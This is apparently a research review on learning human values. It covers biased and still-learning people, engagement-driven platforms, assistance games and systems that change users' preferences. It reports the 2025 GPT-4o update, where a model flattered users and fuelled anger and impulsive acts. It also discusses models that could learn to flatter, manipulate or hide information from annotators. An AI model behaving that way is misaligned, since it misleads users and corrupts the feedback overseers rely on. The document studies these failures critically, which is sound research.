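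The exact algorithm did well even with several biased agents, as long as they made no random errors. When an otherwise perfect planner did make random errors, the algorithm collected only 9% of the possible reward, because it treated the errors as deliberate. Shah and colleagues conclude that learners need a middle ground between assuming specific biases and learning everything from data. Better networks would reduce the losses from poor planning, but learners would still need a starting assumption. Shah and colleagues also consider it a strong assumption that a person has the same biases across tasks. People probably use different shortcuts when driving than when choosing a pension.

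### People who are still finding out what they like

Most of these methods assume that a person already knows what she wants, even if she pursues it badly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out. Its example is a person who tries many kinds of films before she discovers that she likes thrillers most. She learns how much she enjoyed each film, but the recommendation system has data only on which films she chose.

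What the system can infer depends on how she learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first consider someone whose regret grows more slowly than the number of choices she makes. Regret here means the total enjoyment she has missed by not choosing her favourite every time. If her regret is 10 after 100 films and 100 after 10,000, she has missed an average of 0.1 per film over the first 100, but only 0.01 per film over all 10,000.

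The system can then simply guess each time that her latest choice is her favourite. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 more than her own regret. The system therefore learns what she likes best about as fast as she does.

They also prove that the system can't be sure of learning anything else about her preferences. Suppose she watches only thrillers. She may love thrillers and hate everything else, or she may enjoy all films equally. Her regret is zero in both cases, and her choices are identical. However long the system watches her, it won't know what to recommend if thrillers become unavailable.

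The other kind of person chooses by the logistic rule, using estimates of her own enjoyment that become more accurate over time. Since she sometimes picks options she likes less, the system can learn about those too. It counts how often she chooses each kind of film and converts the proportions into rewards. Suppose she watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. With a rationality parameter of 1, the reward for thrillers is ln(60/30) ≈ 0.7 higher than for comedies, and the reward for comedies is ln(30/10) ≈ 1.1 higher than for documentaries.

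Her early experiments distort these counts, but less and less as she makes more choices. If she chose comedies for half of her first 100 films and for 10% of the films after that, comedies would make up 14% of her first 1,000 films and 10.4% of her first 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average error in the inferred rewards shrinks over time, provided that she tries every option and doesn't choose any too rarely. They conjecture but don't prove that, for this kind of person, a system could also match her pattern of choices closely and reliably pick out her favourite.

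A less consistent person can reveal more about her preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) contains another example, in which someone has to decide whether to risk falling into a hole to reach a reward. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so an observer can't tell from her choice which reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can learn which one she prefers.

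Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the logistic rule still doesn't capture the limits of human thinking, because someone can follow it exactly only if she estimates her rewards perfectly. Their guarantee also requires her estimates to approach a fixed reward function. This is plausible for films, since she can watch hundreds, but much less plausible for Ruth's decision about having a child.

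## Designing value learners for people unsure of their values

A value learner for Ruth has to work for someone who can't practise her choice, may answer differently when a question is reworded, and may start to want different things while the learner is observing her. Researchers have proposed several designs that would help with some of these difficulties. Most of the evidence for them comes from proofs and simulations, though problems have already appeared in one widely used product.

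### A user with two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why many people regret the time they spend on online platforms. The platform in its model is designed to make users happy, but it can observe only what they do. The paper compares this to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl, in which case refilling it could make things worse.

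Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each video or post, there is a probability p that impulse carries her on to the next one before she thinks about leaving. Otherwise her considered side decides. There is also a probability q, after each item, that she still wants more. While she does, an item is worth v to her on average, and afterwards it is worth nothing. Every item costs her W, the value of what she could have done instead. This gives two formulas:

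items watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items she wants, and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. Her considered side can foresee this, so she doesn't open the app if the net benefit would be negative. Here are some invented cases with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items she wants | Items she watches | Net benefit |
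|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 10/11 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly harder again | 0.8 | 12/13 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these changes double her viewing from 5 items to 10, but one doubles her benefit and the other halves it. A platform that sees only how long she stays can't tell the two changes apart. If it keeps making its content harder to put down, her viewing rises until she gets no benefit from it, and then she abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the content that maximises viewing always leaves the user with zero benefit. This might explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

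Content that appeals to impulse can also be better. Suppose each item is worth 3 + p, so that items that are harder to put down are also slightly more enjoyable. She then benefits most when p is about 0.55, where she watches about 6 items and gains 11.5. She watches the most, about 20 items, when p is about 0.94, but gains nothing.

More generally, Kleinberg and colleagues show that the content that maximises viewing can be worse for users than the best content available for two reasons. It may be harder to put down (a higher p), or it may hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos when a short one would have been enough. If none of the available content is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising viewing is close to the best policy.

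A platform could find out which situation it is in by asking people how long they had wanted to stay. In the table, the users who watch 10 items would answer 10 in one case and 5 in the other. The platform could also survey people after sessions of different lengths. If reported benefit rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down. Minimising regretted time would be a bad goal, though, because regretted time is also zero when nobody opens the app.

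The model hasn't been fitted to a real platform's data here, but some evidence suggests that how much people use a platform can overstate how much they benefit from it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomised study from before the 2018 US election in which people who gave up Facebook reported higher well-being.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered side's preferences as the person's actual preferences. This seems fine for crisps, but it wouldn't have helped the accountant, because her considered side chose the partnership. It also isn't obvious that Ruth's pang at a friend's pregnancy should count for less than her career plans just because the pang is quick and unreflective.

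### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew it four days later because the model had become sycophantic, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, lennxa reproduces OpenAI's admission that, besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

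OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

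For example, suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before launch. It tried the update on a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies, and how much they used the model. It also had testers try the model by hand, which it called "vibe checks" (quoted in Willison, 2025), but it didn't explicitly ask them to look for sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that the good results with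 users persuaded the company to launch it.

The user trial was a poor check on this failure because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If people press thumbs-up when a model flatters them, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let users adjust the model's behaviour more. The diagnosis is the company's own, and it called it an early assessment. OpenAI made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. The episode is still good evidence that a model can win approval for individual replies and become one that many users don't want.

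Measuring satisfaction later would fix part of the problem, because it gives people time to discover a mistake. Someone who quit her job because the model praised a bad business plan might give its reply a thumbs-up that evening and a thumbs-down a year later. But a longer delay also gives the model more time to change people's minds. If it agrees every day for a month that a man's brother has treated him terribly, he may end the month angrier with his brother and quite satisfied with the model.

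### Combining several kinds of evidence

OpenAI was already combining several signals, but the balance between them went wrong. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that learns one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops (when a supervisor interrupts the machine), without anyone having to set the balance by hand.

For each kind of feedback, the method needs a formula for how likely that feedback would be if a given reward function were the true one. Comparisons follow the logistic rule. Ratings depend on the person's thresholds, which needn't be evenly spaced. For example, a performance worth 7 might get three stars because it falls between thresholds at 5 and 8. The person becomes more likely to stop the machine as its mistakes add up. The learner multiplies these probabilities and favours reward functions that make all the feedback likely.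 Feedback automatically counts for less if its formula treats it as noisier.

Baur and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks, using a scale where a machine that acts at random scores 0 and one trained on the true reward function scores 100.

| Feedback | Grid with traps | Landing a spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 78 | 48 |
| Demonstrations only | 47 | 116 |
| Ratings only | 60 | 57 |
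| Stops only | 46 | 69 |
| All four | 95 | 94 |

Combining every kind of feedback worked much better than any single kind on the grid, but worse than demonstrations alone for landing the spacecraft. The combined learner also received more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues held the total fixed, combinations matched or beat the best single kind on continuous-control tasks such as the landing, but on the grids, using only one informative kind was often better.

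Combining feedback also protected the learner against some wrong assumptions. On two of the grids, the learner kept at least 90% of its performance when comparisons, ratings or stops were less reliable than it assumed, but only 38% to 50% when demonstrations were.

All this feedback came from simulated people, each with a single reward function. Baur and colleagues acknowledge that real people may be biased or inconsistent, but the single reward function is the bigger problem for this report. A heroin user's purchases mostly reflect wanting, his ratings of each dose reflect liking, and his statement that he wants to stop reflects what he endorses. A learner that fits one reward function to all three may end up with a compromise that describes none of them.

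The method also assumes that the kinds of feedback are independent given the reward function. It can therefore count one mistake several times, as the logistic model did with the accountant's ten yearly decisions. If her choices, her words and her elation at the offer each favour the hypothesis that partnership suits her by 4 to 1, the method reaches odds of 64 to 1, even if all three came from the same mistaken picture of what partners do. Adding her heart rate when she opened the letter wouldn't help much, since that picture would have affected it too. The method can accept bodily signals, but someone would have to specify how likely a racing heart is for each thing she might value.

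Looking for disagreements between the kinds of evidence may be more useful than averaging them away. Baur and colleagues suggest that their learner's remaining uncertainty can help with this. If what the heroin user buys conflicts with what he says, a learner could ask him about the conflict before buying anything.

### Inferring values from other values

Some things that people care about never show up in any kind of feedback. Ruth has never had a scorpion in her bedroom, so she has never fled from one, rated one or complained about one. Anyone who knows that she values her health can still predict that she would mind. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* argues that a machine could make the same kind of prediction, because people value many things for the difference they make to other things. Its formula comes down to this:

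value of an outcome = its value in itself + the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person values

The main example is Miriam, who gets a flu shot. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to her, and she thinks the shot will cut her chance of catching it from 15% to 5%. That reduction is worth 10. If a sore arm is worth −2, the shot is worth 8. If she found out she was immune to the flu, the same formula would give −2, but a learner that had recorded only that she likes flu shots would keep booking them.

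A learner can also reason in the other direction, from a woman's flu shot to her wish to avoid the flu, though she might have gotten the shot only because her employer insisted. The method's biggest advantage over statistics comes when nothing similar has happened before. A music service can predict that someone will like a band because similar listeners did, but there are no past reactions to an unprecedented disaster. People can still predict that almost everyone would want to avoid one.

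This could help Ruth with some decisions. If she were unsure about taking a job in another city, a learner that had inferred she wanted to see her niece every week could show her that moving would make this difficult. But it couldn't determine whether she should have a child, because she values love and company, as well as her freedom, for their own sake, and neither is a means to the other.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) handles competing values by giving each one its own reward function and then learning how much weight each person puts on it. The paper illustrates this with simulated firefighters and simulated drivers on a road network like Shanghai's. The drivers' weights are hard to learn because the values overlap. If the quickest route is usually also the safest, a driver's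 choices reveal little about whether she cares about speed or safety. Ruth presents a further difficulty because she may have no settled weights to learn.

A learner that reasons from ends to means also has to decide what to do about false beliefs. Someone may value smoking only because he thinks it is harmless. Given his beliefs, he does value it, as de Font-Reaulx's formula implies, but the proposal leaves open whether a machine should get him cigarettes. The proposal rests on argument and includes no experiment on how well such a learner would predict people's values.

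Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, also want learners to record why people want things. They point out that someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in a list of preferences whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Economists can exclude choices influenced by addiction, or correct for what people don't know, but then they need an outside standard for what counts as addiction or as enough knowledge.

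Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which would distinguish lasting values from fads, addictions and changes caused by outside pressure. An assistant with such a model might learn that a user who asks about her health cares about feeling lively rather than living as long as possible. They say these models are still mostly theoretical. A model that uses people's reasons also needs a way to check them. In one experiment, people who didn't notice that the photograph they chose had been swapped for another gave good reasons for choosing the one they were shown.

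### Staying uncertain and asking

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines that aim to satisfy a person's preferences, but start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from the person's behavior. Researchers call this an assistance game, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is the standard mathematical version. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts. It also has a reason to let the person switch it off, because the person's wish to do so is evidence that it was about to do something they wouldn't like.

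How much an assistant gains by asking the accountant depends on how much she knows. Suppose the assistant could arrange her partnership. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the partnership would be good for her, worth 10, and a 40% chance that it would be bad, worth −10. Turning the partnership down is worth 0. If the assistant goes ahead without asking, the expected result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. The table shows what happens if it asks her first.

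| How often her answer is right | Expected result if the assistant knows this | Expected result if it assumes she is always right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |

If she always knows, asking triples the expected result. If she is right 75% of the time, asking is still worth a small interruption. If she is guessing, her answer carries no information, and an assistant that believes her does worse than one that never asked, because it turns down the partnership half the time.

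The real accountant, though, would have said yes with complete confidence in year five whether or not partnership was going to suit her. Her answer therefore provides no information, however sincere it is, and the expected result stays at 2. An assistant that trusted her would expect 10 and see no point in looking for more evidence, so it would lose the main benefit of having started out uncertain.

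An assistant could partly avoid this by asking about things Ruth is likely to know. She could probably say which parts of her present job she enjoys, and the assistant could find out how partners spend their days. It should also consider that a question may have no answer yet. A standard assistance game assumes that the person has fixed preferences and that enough evidence would reveal them. If Ruth has no settled preference, an assistant that assumes she has one may never stop asking.

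Trying something can be more informative than answering a question about it. Suppose the accountant could do a partner's work for three months, and would then have a 90% chance of judging correctly whether it suited her. The expected result rises to 0.54 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 = 5. Even if the trial itself makes her worse off by 1, this is better than asking someone who is right 75% of the time. But the calculation doesn't account for the possibility that three months as a partner might change what suits her as well as reveal it.

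### When the learner changes the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, replaces the fixed reward function with one that can change over time, partly because of what the system does. In its central example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now would rate each showing at −100, and would want the system not to show him the theories even if he had already come to believe them. Once he was a believer, he would rate each showing at +100 and want the system to continue.

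If Bob rates each step as it happens, the first one scores −100 and every later one scores +100. The total is positive from the third step onwards and reaches 800 after ten steps. The same ten steps score −1,000 by the standards Bob started with. More data about Bob can't settle which total to use, since both correctly describe what he would say.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose judgement counts. Five of them are enough to show the pattern.

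| Whose judgement counts | What the system does to Bob | Where the rule goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him, if it has at least three steps | It rewards making people easier to please |
| Bob at the end | Converts him, even if it has only one step | It ignores everything he thought beforehand |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone | It would keep him a believer if he had started as one |
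| Bob now, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | In other cases it favours clickbait, whose costs come later |
| Every version of Bob must do at least as well as with no system | Nothing | It often forbids anything useful |

Relying on the person's original wishes doesn't even prevent unwanted change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this wish encourages him to become one. He does and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original wish.

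Each of the eight rules either permitted influence that people would object to or was too cautious to be practical. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without such a rule.

About a year before the GPT-4o update, they also argued that the usual way of training language models resembles the rule that relies on Bob at the end. An annotator judges a reply after reading it, so a model can do well by changing what she thinks as well as by being useful. They warned that without special precautions, it might learn to flatter her, sound authoritative or hide information. Their analysis also suggests a limit to OpenAI's remedy of rewarding long-term satisfaction. This should discourage replies that people soon regret, as it discourages clickbait, but it can also reward a model for slowly and lastingly changing someone's opinions.

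Carroll and colleagues judge whether a system has influenced someone by comparing how her preferences develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. Nobody can observe that alternative for Ruth, who might have changed her mind anyway after talking to her sister. A company with many users could get closer to an answer by randomizing the order of its assistant's questions. If people who were asked first about old age ended up wanting children more often than people who were asked first about free evenings, the company would know that its questions were having an effect, but not which group had been misled.

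### Limits on how a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran object that the strictest rule in the table is almost trivial, since a system can always satisfy it by doing nothing. They also think that systems can't avoid influencing what people want. They propose constructive alignment, in which a system tries to improve a person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. They distinguish what the system does from how its designers set up the interaction, such as which options it presents and how it words its questions, so that the designers are also responsible for the influence of that setup.

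One approach divides preferences into four layers: passing wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who she is, and abstract values. The system estimates the conflict between the layers at each step and must keep the total over time below some tolerance. It must also ensure that the person, as she is at the end, doesn't regret what happened.

Both limits could have bad effects. Suppose that Ruth's conflict about children measures 0.5 a month and the tolerance is 3. If she takes a year to decide, the total is 6, which exceeds the tolerance. If the system talks her into a decision after one month, the total is 0.5. The limit therefore gives the system an incentive to hurry her, even though her conflict may be an accurate response to a hard choice. The limit on regret has the same weakness as relying on Bob's view at the end, because if Bob has become a contented believer by then, he will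 have no regrets.

Kanwal and Tran also say that changes in what people value should rest on sound beliefs and be protected from manipulation. These requirements would rule out what happened to Bob, and they seem to matter more than the other two. They are also harder to turn into a formula, since someone has to decide what counts as manipulation. The proposal is a sketch, which Kanwal and Tran present as a starting point for further work.

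A more modest rule would require agreement both before and after an experience. A learner could ask Ruth beforehand whether she would mind if a month with her niece changed what she wants, then ask her afterwards whether she was glad to have done it, and show her what she had said at the start. This rule would protect Bob, who would refuse at the start, but not Derek, who would agree to become a poet and learn only afterwards that he hated it. The rule therefore works best for things people can undo, which include a month of babysitting or three months of a partner's work but not having a child.
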